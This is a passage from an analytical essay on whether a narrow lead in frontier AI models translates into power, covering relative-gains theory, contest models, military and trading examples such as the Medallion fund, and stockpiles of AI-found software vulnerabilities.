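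Money is the most likely reason for a larger retreat from open weights. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, said in 2025 that open-weight models are expensive to build and often have no clear way to recover their cost. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no advertising or cloud business to help fund theirs. Chinese state funds support both companies, along with Alibaba and Z.ai, because the government sees open models as a route to leadership in AI by 2030. The government could lose that motive if Chinese models took the lead, because open releases would then give away China's advantage.

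Open-weight developers will probably keep publishing, but later and with more conditions. RedMonk finds that the wait between announcing a model and releasing its weights has grown, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to business. Meta released the weights for Llama 2 the day it announced the model, released those for Llama 3.1 after 96 days, and never released those for a later model, Behemoth. Even when an open-weight developer has caught up with the frontier, everyone else waits an extra month for each month it delays release.

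## Why a relative lead can matter more than total gains in a contest

A lead of a few months matters a great deal in some activities and very little in others. A hospital that gets a better diagnostic model half a year after another hospital still treats its patients better than before, and that absolute gain is what it wants. An army that gets a better model half a year after its enemy may already have lost the war, because it needs a relative gain, an improvement larger than its enemy's.

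### When states care who gains more

Scholars of international relations argued about relative and total gains throughout the 1980s and 1990s. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, pointed out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that no world government protects states from one another. A state that may one day fight its trading partner therefore has to ask which of them will gain more from a deal. Neoliberal institutionalists, such as Robert Keohane, assumed that states mainly want to be better off than before, and thought that international institutions could help them cooperate.

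Joseph Grieco, a realist, turned Waltz's worry into a formula in 1988:

U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's model, a state values a deal at its own gain minus k times the gap between its partner's gain and its own, where k is how much the state minds that gap. Suppose a trade agreement gives one country 10 units and its partner 20. If k is 0, the country values the deal at 10 and signs. If k is 1.5, it values the deal at −5 and refuses, even though signing would make it richer. Grieco expected k to be higher between rivals than between close allies.

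Duncan Snidal replied that concern over relative gains fades as the number of states grows. If there are only two, whatever one loses in rank the other gains. If there are many, a state that refuses a deal with one partner falls behind all the others that keep trading. In a 1993 exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with another proof of his result. Mosher (2003) argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that the result still depended on two inaccurate assumptions. Snidal did accept that relative gains can matter when a few states dominate, as the United States and China do in frontier AI.

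Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that states worry about relative gains because of the constraints they face. In his model, states care only about their own absolute gains, and they can trade with or attack each other. If war would hurt an attacker too much for any state to start one, the state that gained less from trade can still enjoy what it gained. If war would do an attacker little enough harm that attacking could be worthwhile, the state that gained more can use the difference to conquer its partner. The partner's relative loss then leads to an absolute loss later, so even a state that doesn't care about its rank would refuse the deal.

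Powell (1996) examines when a state would actually use force. War becomes likely when a state's share of the benefits falls well short of what its strength could win. In simplified form, a state attacks if

p − q > c

where p is the share it expects to win by fighting, q is the share it already has, and c is the cost of fighting as a fraction of the whole prize. Suppose two states each hold half of a territory, and a war would cost a tenth of its value. A state that expects to win 55 percent by fighting would lose more than it gained. A state that expects 71 percent would come out ahead. The same reasoning applies outside war whenever one party can take something from another without its agreement, for example by breaking into its computers.

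Some political scientists think the debate over absolute and relative gains was misconceived. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a teacher's blog post, argues that when two states divide a fixed prize, every gain is relative, and that whatever they earn later from peace is a separate benefit. It also criticises the usual classroom model of cooperation, in which two players do better over many rounds if neither cheats, because there are no later rounds if one player can eliminate the other in the first. Anyone who expects AI developers or governments to share because they will need each other later is assuming that none of them will get far enough ahead to stop needing the others.

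A state can also benefit from a lead without fighting. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models two states whose weapons influence how they settle their disputes, even if neither attacks. A secret capability works poorly for this kind of pressure because a rival that doesn't know about it has no reason to give way, so the holder has to use it or reveal it.

### Converting a lead into a chance of winning

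Economists use a contest success function to convert two sides' strengths into a probability of winning. A common version is

p = x<sup>m</sup> / (x<sup>m</sup> + y<sup>m</sup>)

where p is one side's chance of winning, x is its strength, y is its opponent's strength, and m is how strongly strength decides the outcome. If m is 0, the contest is a coin toss. If m is very large, the stronger side almost always wins.

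Suppose one side is 1.2 times as strong as the other. At m = 1, its chance of winning is 1.2 / 2.2, or 55 percent. At m = 5, its strength counts as 1.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 2.49, so its chance is 2.49 / 3.49, or 71 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other leads.

| Lead in strength | Chance of winning at m = 1 | At m = 2 | At m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 52% | 55% | 62% |
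| 1.2 times | 55% | 59% | 71% |
| 2 times | 67% | 80% | 97% |

For a given m, each side's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of their strengths. If a new model doubles the strength of both sides, their chances stay the same. If only one of two equal sides gets the model, its chance rises from 50 percent to 67 percent at m = 1 and to 97 percent at m = 5. For a 90 percent chance of winning, a side needs nine times its opponent's strength at m = 1 but only about 1.55 times at m = 5.

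Repetition also makes a small lead more valuable. A side with a 55 percent chance of winning each contest has about an 84 percent chance of winning the majority of 101 independent ones. A trading firm or a hacking group can repeat its contest thousands of times, while a candidate for president usually gets one or two attempts.

Some contests favour one side even when both are equally strong, as when a defender holds prepared ground. Multiplying the attacker's x<sup>m</sup> by a third, where x is the attacker's strength, models this advantage. The attacker then needs three times the defender's strength for an even chance at m = 1, but only about 1.25 times at m = 5.

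A model that answers 20 percent more test questions does not make its owner 1.2 times as strong in this formula, and might make no difference to a particular contest. Nobody has a reliable value of m for contests fought with AI, so any ranking of those contests is a matter of judgement.

### Which contests a small lead can decide

Cyber operations are probably among the contests where a relative lead matters most. An intruder either gets into a system or doesn't, and one flaw can be enough, so a model slightly better at finding flaws may succeed where another fails completely. Kimi K3, for example, never gained full control of a target on ExploitBench, where the strongest closed models often did. But those targets had no active defenders. A defender who runs an equally good model first can fix the flaw, so the value of the lead also depends on whether attack or defence is easier in software.

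The value of a small lead in model quality depends on the market. Such a lead could be worth a fortune to a trader, because when two traders notice the same mispriced share, the faster one can take the entire profit, however small the difference in speed. It could be worth almost nothing to a company selling a writing assistant, because many customers will accept a slightly worse product that is cheaper or already installed.

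In a two-person election, a candidate with 50.1 percent of the votes wins the whole office. But campaigning changes few votes, because many people decided long ago which party to support, so better persuasion software would matter mostly in close elections. A party that gets equivalent software the day after an election has to wait years to use it in the next one.

War is harder to classify because a lead can decide a battle without deciding the war. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Future of Warfare* (2015), his testimony to a US Senate committee, that even a small edge, such as a slightly longer-range missile or a longer spear, can lead to dramatically different outcomes. The 1991 Gulf War fits his claim. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how coalition forces with precision weapons, stealth aircraft and better surveillance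 drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in a 100-hour ground campaign.

The same article gives reasons for doubt. American forces defeated Iraq's regular army quickly in 2003, but their technology did much less against the insurgency that followed. Russia's hypersonic missiles have done little more damage in Ukraine than ordinary ballistic missiles, partly because Ukrainian defences shot many of them down. Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military power, found that the two sides in land wars between 1956 and 1992 had technology less than three years apart on average. A lead of a few months is well within that range, and methods of fighting probably explain more of the results.

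Litigation is probably one of the contests where a lead in AI matters least. A better model could find a useful email among a million documents, but it cannot change the facts or the law, and the other side can read the argument and answer it. Many cases settle, and if a model raises a claimant's chance of winning $1 million from 50 to 55 percent, a settlement that reflects the odds rises by about $50,000. The defendant may also have time to buy an equivalent model before the case ends.

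### Gains that everyone can have at once

Most uses of AI are not contests. A new drug, a better weather forecast or a mathematical proof helps many people, and one person's benefit takes nothing from another's. Scharre argued in an earlier essay, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, that a country's most consequential advantages may come from such civilian uses over the long term, because productivity gains compound.

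But absolute gains can become relative ones if some countries get them much earlier. Scharre's example is the Industrial Revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia's grew by 7 percent. In 1790 China had roughly a third of world manufacturing, and Europe and India had about a quarter each. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. Factories benefited any country that built them, but countries that industrialised late, or not at all, suffered greatly from the delay.

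Contests can also leave everyone worse off. Two countries can spend huge sums on weapons and end up with the same balance of power but less money for everything else. Scharre also worries that armies will automate decisions to keep up with each other's speed until commanders can no longer control the fighting. Automated trading has similarly contributed to "flash crashes", sudden collapses in price, in financial markets. Regulators responded by making exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast. Countries at war have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on such limits themselves.

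### What a model needs before it becomes power

Complements are things that make each other more valuable, such as a car and a road. A better model needs complements too. Depending on the contest, it may need computers, weapons, factories, money, or people who know what to do with its answers. Economists often represent this with a formula such as

x = A<sup>0.3</sup>K<sup>0.7</sup>

where x is strength, A is the quality of the model and K is the quantity of everything else. The exponents here are only illustrative. A side with a model twice as good as its rival's, and the same equipment, is 2<sup>0.3</sup> or about 1.23 times as strong. A rival with the worse model and 1.5 times the equipment is 1.5<sup>0.7</sup> or about 1.33 times as strong as it would otherwise be, which is enough to overtake. Even at m = 5, the side with the better model would then win only about 41 percent of the time.

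In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which are useful only as parts of other things. He argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on what it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. His best-known example is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. As the world's best operator of battleships, the British navy first imagined using carriers to launch planes that would spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into mobile airfields and overtook the British.

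Horowitz argued in 2018 that if commercial companies lead AI development and armies can adapt their products, the technology will spread quickly and the first user will gain little. If the important military uses come instead from military research, or only the richest countries can afford the computing power, early users could keep a larger advantage. He was writing about systems built for one task, but his distinction also applies to frontier models. Commercial companies build them, which favours rapid spread, but the companies can refuse to sell the best ones.

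Complements to AI can grow slowly even in a leading country, as American drones show. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, begun in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced hundreds. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. Small drones use parts developed for hobbyists, a market that the Chinese company DJI dominates, and the Pentagon does not want to depend on those parts. Pilots have also protected their jobs. The navy turned its planned carrier-based combat drones into tankers so that they would refuel crewed fighters instead of replacing them.

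### Whether drones and AI level the field

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, July/August 2026), Scharre argues that the United States has lost the kind of lead it had in 1991 and will not get it back. He begins with the 39-day war between the United States and Iran. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes without achieving their objectives, while Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. A Patriot missile costs $4 million, and the Iranian drone it shoots down may cost $35,000 or less. Similarly, *How to Adapt in an Era of Algorithm Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) describes a soldier using a commercial drone with a $500 payload to disable a $5 million tank.

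Scharre expects AI to spread in the same way. The US military was probably the first to make significant battlefield use of large language models, which it used to choose targets and plan strikes during the Iran war. He thinks China's military will have equally capable models within months, because Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, and that other armies and armed groups will get them too. New models would then arrive faster than any army could learn to use them, so the advantage would go to whoever adopted them best. He thinks withholding models could stretch a three-month American lead to 18 months, and that the Pentagon should use that time to adapt. The 18-month figure looked optimistic by the autumn, when GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in some of Anthropic's hacking tests.

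Others draw a different lesson from the same wars. Another article in Foreign Affairs says cheap drones have succeeded in Ukraine partly because neither side controls the air, which is unusual. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that, all else being equal, AI strongly helps major powers against smaller ones, and blames the American failure in Iran on an obsolete military. *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* predicts that the levelling will be temporary, because superpowers will be able to give AI-powered drones context that smaller countries lack.

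The Iran war is better evidence about cheap weapons than about AI. Iran did most of its damage with missiles and drones, and the side that used language models failed to get what it wanted. Scharre's argument is also compatible with a large and lasting inequality in computing power, which he compares to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. If two countries have the same model, the one that can run ten times as many copies is stronger. OpenAI used about 10,000 copies on its mathematics problems, and a rival with the same model and a tenth of the chips could have run about 1,000. For this reason Scharre wants tighter export controls on chips, even though he thinks the models will spread.

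### Ding's case for spreading technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, matter more than any one new industry, and that a country gains most by spreading them across many industries. Many scholars have instead thought that a country rises by inventing an important new industry, dominating it for a time, and using the profits to overtake its rivals.

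Ding tests the two explanations on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain gained from mechanising many trades, and it had plenty of mechanics who could adapt machines to new uses. In the second, Germany led in chemicals and had excellent science, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by spreading machine-based manufacturing more widely. In the third, Japan led in important parts of the electronics industry during the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, which Ding attributes to American firms adopting computers across more of the economy. In all three cases, he emphasises training large numbers of ordinary engineers, who carry a technology from one industry to the next.

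If Ding is right, a country that keeps its best AI models inside a few companies may be weakening itself in the long run. Its hospitals, factories and small firms would miss the productivity gains, while another country could grow faster by spreading slightly worse models widely. A country can spread a technology at home without giving it to rivals, although a model that millions of people can use is easier to copy.

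But Ding explains which economy leads after several decades, so his three cases cannot show whether a monopoly could decide a contest that ends in a week. The strongest military examples offer mixed evidence. The 1991 ground war took 100 hours, but the United States had spent years building the weapons and training people to use them. Ultra was of little use until the Allies could pass it safely to commanders, and the United States had few bombs for most of its atomic monopoly.

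Ding's argument doesn't apply to a quick contest when the holder of a capability already has the people and resources needed to use it. An intelligence agency already employs hackers and analysts. A political party already has candidates and campaign staff, and if better software wins it an election, it can hold office for years. A trading firm may need even less preparation, since it already has money and a connection to the exchange.

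## Secret trading algorithms as an edge that pays without spreading

Quantitative trading firms use computers to find patterns in market prices and trade on them. A firm with a few hundred employees can earn billions of dollars this way without selling anything to the public. The most successful firms guard their methods closely, because a trading method loses much of its value once other traders know it.

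### Profits from other people's mistakes

Suppose a pension fund needs cash quickly and sells a large block of shares in one company. The sale pushes the price from $50 to $49.80, although nothing about the company has changed. A trader whose software recognises the pattern buys at $49.80 and sells at $50 a few hours later. The profit of 20 cents a share comes from the pension fund, which sold too fast. In other cases the profit comes from investors who overreact to news, or who notice it late.

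If ten more firms learn the pattern, they will all buy as soon as the price dips. Their buying might stop the fall at $49.97, leaving 3 cents to compete over, perhaps less than it costs to trade. The pension fund gets a better price, and the first trader loses a source of profit.

Finance professors publish patterns of this kind, which lets researchers measure how disclosure affects them. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics, such as a company's size or recent share price, that earlier studies had found to predict share returns. For each one, they built a portfolio that bought the 20% of shares with the best predicted returns and bet against the 20% with the worst. They compared its returns in three periods: the years the original study covered, the gap between those years and publication (56 months on average),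 and the years after publication.

The average portfolio earned 0.58 percent a month during the original sample, 0.40 percent between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.26 percent after publication. Using a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record, McLean and Pontiff estimate that returns were 26 percent lower after the sample ended and 58 percent lower after publication. The first decline is mostly due to luck, because researchers who test many patterns will find some that worked only by chance, and those stop working whether or not anybody reads the paper. Some traders may have seen early drafts, so luck accounts for at most 26 points of the decline. The remaining 32 points are a minimum estimate of the decline caused by investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it.

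Other results support this explanation. Trading in the affected shares rose after publication, and profits held up better where shares were hard to trade or risky to hold. The drop in profits also remained after the researchers allowed for a general decline over time. But publication did not eliminate the profits. Academics could find these patterns in public data, so a firm's private methods may lose more or less than these did when they leak.

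### The Medallion fund

The best-known secret trading method belongs to Renaissance Technologies, founded by James Simons, a mathematician and former US government codebreaker. Its Medallion fund began in 1988 with $20 million. Most of what outsiders know about the fund's results comes from *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), a history by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. From 1988 to 2018 the fund returned an average of 66.1 percent a year before fees and 39.1 percent after them. Renaissance kept the difference, which came largely from its own staff once they owned most of the fund.

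Medallion did not have a losing year before fees in those 31 years. In his 2020 paper *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*, the finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million (PWL Capital, 2020). High risk, a common source of high returns, doesn't explain this record, especially since the fund tended to do well when the market fell. Cornell told Institutional Investor that he had read thousands of papers on investment performance and had "never seen anything like it" (*Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*).

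No investor could have turned $100 into $398.7 million, because the Medallion fund paid out profits instead of reinvesting them all. Guo and Liu (2024) point out in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?* that if it had reinvested everything, the original $20 million would have become $78 trillion by the end of 2018, more than the value of the whole US stock market. The fund's actual trading profits over the period were about $104 billion. They estimate a compound return of 31.8 percent a year, assuming that the money paid out earned nothing afterwards. This estimate is the better guide to how fast the fund could make its owners richer, though the higher return implied by the $398.7 million figure better reflects how good the trading was.

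Medallion may have made its money from a small edge repeated over many trades. Zuckerman reports that Robert Mercer, who later ran the firm with a colleague, told a friend that it was right on about 50.75 percent of its trades. If wins and losses are the same size, a trader with that record has about a 52 percent chance of being ahead after 100 independent trades and about a 93 percent chance after 10,000. Medallion's best years were years of panic or upheaval. In Guo and Liu's figures it earned 128 percent in 2000, 137 percent in 2007 and 152 percent in 2008, when frightened investors were probably making more mistakes than usual.

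### Why more money would not have helped

Renaissance stopped accepting new outside investors in Medallion in 1993, and by the mid-2000s it had returned the remaining outsiders' money. It also limited the fund to about $5 billion for most of the 2000s and about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018. A fund that earns 70 percent a year could easily attract more money, but Renaissance would have struggled to use it because large purchases push up prices.

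Suppose a firm finds a share priced 1 percent too low, and every $10 million it invests narrows that gap by 0.1 percentage points.

| Amount invested | Mispricing left for the firm | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.9% | $90,000 |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $250,000 |
| $60 million | 0.4% | $240,000 |
| $90 million | 0.1% | $90,000 |
| $100 million | 0% | $0 |

The firm earns the most by investing $50 million. If it finds one such opportunity on each of 250 trading days, it makes $62.5 million a year, and having $50 billion available would not increase that profit. Real prices move in a more complicated way, but investing beyond a certain amount still reduces profit.

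In the same example, if the mispricing leaks to a second firm and each firm invests the amount that maximizes its own profit, each puts in about $33 million and earns $111,000. Their combined $222,000 is less than one firm made alone. With ten firms, each earns about $8,000 and the total drops to $83,000. The rest of the profit goes to whoever was selling the share too cheaply.

Renaissance also ran larger funds for outsiders, with much less impressive results. Simons agreed that they had "done less well", according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). Cornell told Institutional Investor that their returns were "relatively mundane". Zuckerman, in a comment quoted in The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, credits Medallion's results partly to cheap borrowing, better data and the firm's willingness to limit the fund's size.

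Medallion therefore made a few people extremely rich without giving them control of the market. American shares were worth about $51 trillion at the end of 2020, and Medallion's $10 billion was 0.02 percent of that. Even if Renaissance had used borrowed money to hold 20 times as much, it would have held less than 0.5 percent of the market. The owners could still spend their wealth on politics. Simons, who was worth $23.5 billion in November 2020, gave heavily to Democratic candidates, and Mercer was one of Donald Trump's most important donors in 2016.

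### How trading secrets escape

Medallion's rules against outside investors also helped keep its methods secret, because when staff own a fund, its managers don't have to explain their methods to anyone else. According to PWL Capital, Renaissance's employees are legally bound to secrecy. But trading firms hire from one another, and employees who leave take years of experience with them.

Courts can deal with copied files more easily than with the experience an employee takes to a new job, but even copied files have caused trouble. In 2009 Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, uploaded parts of the bank's trading code to an outside server shortly before he joined a start-up. A federal jury convicted him, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2012. The law on stealing trade secrets then covered only secrets about products made for commerce, and Goldman had never intended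 to sell its system. Later that year Congress extended the law to secrets that their owners only use in-house.

In 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued two former traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, and the hedge fund that had hired them, Millennium Management. According to Hedgeweek, the two left Jane Street in February, and the firm accused them of taking a strategy for trading Indian options that had earned it $1 billion in 2023. BNN Bloomberg reports that the traders replied that they had built the business on their own experience, without any secret "algorithms or automated signals". Millennium pointed out that it had traded in India for years.

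Jane Street had to describe its secret trading strategy to defend it. Judge Paul Engelmayer refused to stop the traders from using the strategy and gave the firm a week to tell him exactly what it accused them of stealing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Ordered to Detail Secret India Trading Strategy* (2024). Jane Street resisted sharing the details with the two traders, arguing that this would help them copy the method more efficiently. The parties settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms. Claims Journal (2024) notes that the case had raised the question of whether a trading strategy can be a trade secret, which the settlement left open.

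It is also unclear how much the alleged theft hurt Jane Street. The firm claimed significant losses, but the defendants argued that its Indian options team had record results in the months after the two traders left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024). If both firms were using the same method, the Indian market must have had room for both, but Millennium may have been doing something different.

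The lawsuit did more damage by attracting the attention of India's market regulator, Sebi. It began looking into the trades after reading about the case, and in 2025 it temporarily barred Jane Street from the Indian market, as *Sebi unravels Jane Street’s ‘sinister’ trades* reports. Sebi also ordered the firm to put about $550 million in escrow, according to The Fashion Law's *The $1B Jane Street Clash Shows the High Stakes of Intangible Assets* (2025). Sebi accused Jane Street of manipulating prices, which the firm denied. If the regulator is right, some of the profits came from breaking the rules rather than from a better method, and secrecy protected that misconduct too.

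### AI models as traders

Publicly available AI models have mostly been poor traders. The clearest evidence comes from Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1 and described in Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Eight leading models each received $10,000 in four competitions and traded US technology shares for two weeks at a time. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Given the same instructions, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades and xAI's Grok made 158. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, thinks the models research well but misjudge how much each piece of information matters. They also trade too often, at the wrong moments and in the wrong amounts.

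A blog that followed 11 such contests found that in each contest at least one model made money, but the typical model was profitable in only two. The contests are short and involve small sums, and developers have released stronger models since May 2026. The contests also test models that anyone can buy. Thousands of traders can use ChatGPT to find the same patterns, so we can learn little from the contests about what a better, private model would earn.

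Models look stronger on narrower tasks. In a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68 percent of the time in the last quarter of 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). But a correct forecast earns nothing if the share price already reflects it. *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* (Mannix, 2026) finds that better mathematical ability has made models plausibly useful for research, and firms already use them to read news and write code. Researchers cannot easily check a model's trading ideas against past prices, because its training data may include what happened. Testers have therefore turned to contests with real money, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Tekoälytyökalut ovat piensijoittajan ulottuvilla* (2026).

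At Poesis, a new ten-person fund company in California, AI agents choose 80 to 100 large American companies and decide when to buy and sell, while people set limits and approve the trades. The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд* reports that Poesis's portfolio lost 0.3 percent in October 2026, when the S&P 500 lost almost 1 percent. One month is too short to judge a fund that plans to hold shares for about three years.

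Knowing a lot about AI does not guarantee trading profits either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, ran a fund called Situational Awareness that bet on companies supplying AI developers and against software companies. Salkunrakentaja reports that its assets fell from about $45 billion to about $10 billion during July 2026. The fund had invested with borrowed money, so when both bets lost, its brokers demanded more collateral and it had to sell its portfolio to the trading firm Citadel below market prices. No AI system made the mistake. Citadel, like a trader buying from a pension fund in a hurry, got a lower price because the seller could not wait.

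### Whether AI developers trade for themselves

No AI developer is publicly known to trade with a frontier model that it withholds from others. The nearest case is DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) reports that High-Flyer uses AI to predict markets and that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, two years before he started DeepSeek. High-Flyer's funds returned an average of 56.6 percent in 2025.

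But this is weak evidence that a frontier model helps. Another Chinese fund manager, Ningbo Lingjun, returned more than 70 percent in the same year, according to Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China’s quant hedge funds outperform* (2026). DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so High-Flyer's rivals can use them too. And in 2023 an executive said that High-Flyer would not use artificial general intelligence to trade shares, according to a Yicai Global headline cited in *High Flyer* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

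Google DeepMind once tried to build a trading system. It discussed a partnership with the asset manager BlackRock from late 2015, then continued alone with more than 20 researchers and engineers before quietly ending the project. Former staff say the system sometimes beat the market in simulations, but that markets proved difficult and the company's leadership cared more about other problems.

Anthropic sells to traders instead. In August 2026 it agreed to build an AI risk analyst with Millennium, a hedge fund that manages more than $92 billion and will test Anthropic's most advanced models on its own work, according to Perfil's *Millennium y Anthropic desarrollarán un analista de riesgos basado en inteligencia artificial*. A month later another hedge fund, ExodusPoint, also announced a partnership with Anthropic (Hedgeweek, *ExodusPoint partners with Anthropic*).

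Developers may become less willing to sell their best models if they decide the models are worth more in-house. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a developer with a narrow lead may do best to build products with its top model and sell only the products, because competition is driving down the price of models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea in July 2026, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands". Outsiders might not notice if a developer quietly began trading. Large investment managers in the United States must list their share holdings every quarter, but these lists would reveal little about a fund that buys and sells within days.

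### Trading secrets and withheld models

The Medallion fund is good evidence for one premise of the worry about power concentration, that a capability can make money without being widely adopted. A small staff used the fund's trading algorithms for three decades and needed no customers. The fund also had good data, fast access to exchanges and lenders willing to finance it. An AI developer would have to acquire these, though it could hire people who know how to do so.

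An AI developer's lead would probably be much shorter than Medallion's. Rivals could not buy access to Medallion's method, test it or train on its answers, and Renaissance could keep replacing patterns that stopped working. But rival AI developers work on similar methods and usually match a frontier model within months, so a developer that traded on its model would have to keep improving it to stay ahead.

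Renaissance gave up very little by turning investors away, since their money would have lowered its returns. But an AI developer that stopped selling its best model would lose revenue it needs for chips, and trading might not make up the loss. Renaissance's Medallion fund, the most successful of its kind, earned about $7 billion a year from 2010 to 2018. The largest AI developers now take in much more than that from customers, though they spend most of it, and most of Medallion's earnings were profit.

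The limit on a trading strategy's size only partly applies to a general model. Each market has a limited supply of pricing mistakes, but one model could trade in many markets, including ones too small to cover a human trader's salary. Buying more of an asset raises its price, but proving one theorem does not make the next one harder to prove, so the limit can disappear outside markets.

A developer that trades would also compete with some of its own customers. Staff on more than 340 investment teams at Millennium use Claude, and they have to trust that Anthropic will not learn from what they type. If Anthropic opened a trading desk, Millennium would have good reason to move its work to another developer.

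## Stockpiles of software vulnerabilities found by AI

A secret software flaw loses most of its value soon after the software's maker learns of it and can fix it. The most valuable kind is a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has had no days to fix. Intelligence agencies, criminals and specialised brokers have collected such flaws for decades. A model like Claude Mythos Preview could build a stockpile much faster than people can, but the stockpile is worth little if others soon find the same flaws.

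A flaw begins as a programmer's mistake and may sit unnoticed for years until someone finds it, perhaps by reading the code or by feeding the program odd inputs until it crashes. The finder can report it to the maker, sell it, or keep it and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. While the finder keeps it, someone else may find the same flaw, which researchers call rediscovery. Once the maker learns of the flaw from a researcher or a victim, its engineers write a patch. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026) cites research finding that flaws stay unpatched for a median of 9 days and an average of 34 even after someone detects an attack. After the maker releases a patch, the flaw still works on every computer whose owner has not installed it.

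### How long flaws stayed secret before AI

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 zero-day flaws that a private group of researchers had found and kept secret. They checked which ones other people had since made public. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years. In a given year, outsiders found about 5.7 percent of the stock. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports that a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter more than 9.5. According to The Intercept (2017), Ablon and Bogart found no pattern that predicted which flaws would last. Makers were no quicker to fix severe flaws than minor ones.

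These figures come from one group's collection, which may be unusual. Another problem, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, is that RAND measured how often a flaw became public, while critics of stockpiling worry about foreign spies who find the same flaw and tell nobody. Brown, whose company Exodus sells exploits and had supplied police with a flaw in the Firefox browser, also thought the estimate was too high, telling Motherboard that the average shelf life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three.

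Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 4,300 flaws reported to software makers and counted how often a second person independently reported the same one. This happened to 12.7 percent of the flaws overall, 10.8 percent of those in the Chrome browser and 21.9 percent of those in Android. For both programs, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. Many researchers search Chrome and Android at the same time, partly for the rewards Google pays, so rediscovery is probably more common there than in obscure software. The rate also depends on how long researchers wait for a second discovery, as Herr and Ablon (2017) note in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, so 12.7 percent and 5.7 percent are not directly comparable.

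### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process and EternalBlue

The US government decides which software flaws to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it set up around 2010. It published the current rules in November 2017. An agency that finds or buys a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about submits it to a board whose members come from the intelligence agencies, the military and civilian departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security. The board weighs the flaw's usefulness for spying, policing or war against the damage others could do to American computers by exploiting it. It also considers harm to US companies and to relations with allies. The rules favour telling the maker in most cases, and each year the board reviews any decision to keep a flaw secret. An agency can avoid the board's review if it got the flaw under an agreement that forbids sharing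 it.

The government told Congress that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had gone through the process in earlier years. It does not publish how many it keeps. A strong AI model could find thousands of flaws for one agency in a month, far more than a committee can discuss one by one. The process applies only to the government, so a company that uses its own model to find flaws in other people's software does not have to submit them.

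In March 2017, FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* noted that RAND's figures could support stockpiling. If outsiders rarely find the flaws an agency keeps, reporting them does little for the public. A month later, a leak showed that the stockpile itself can be exposed, a risk that rediscovery rates don't measure.

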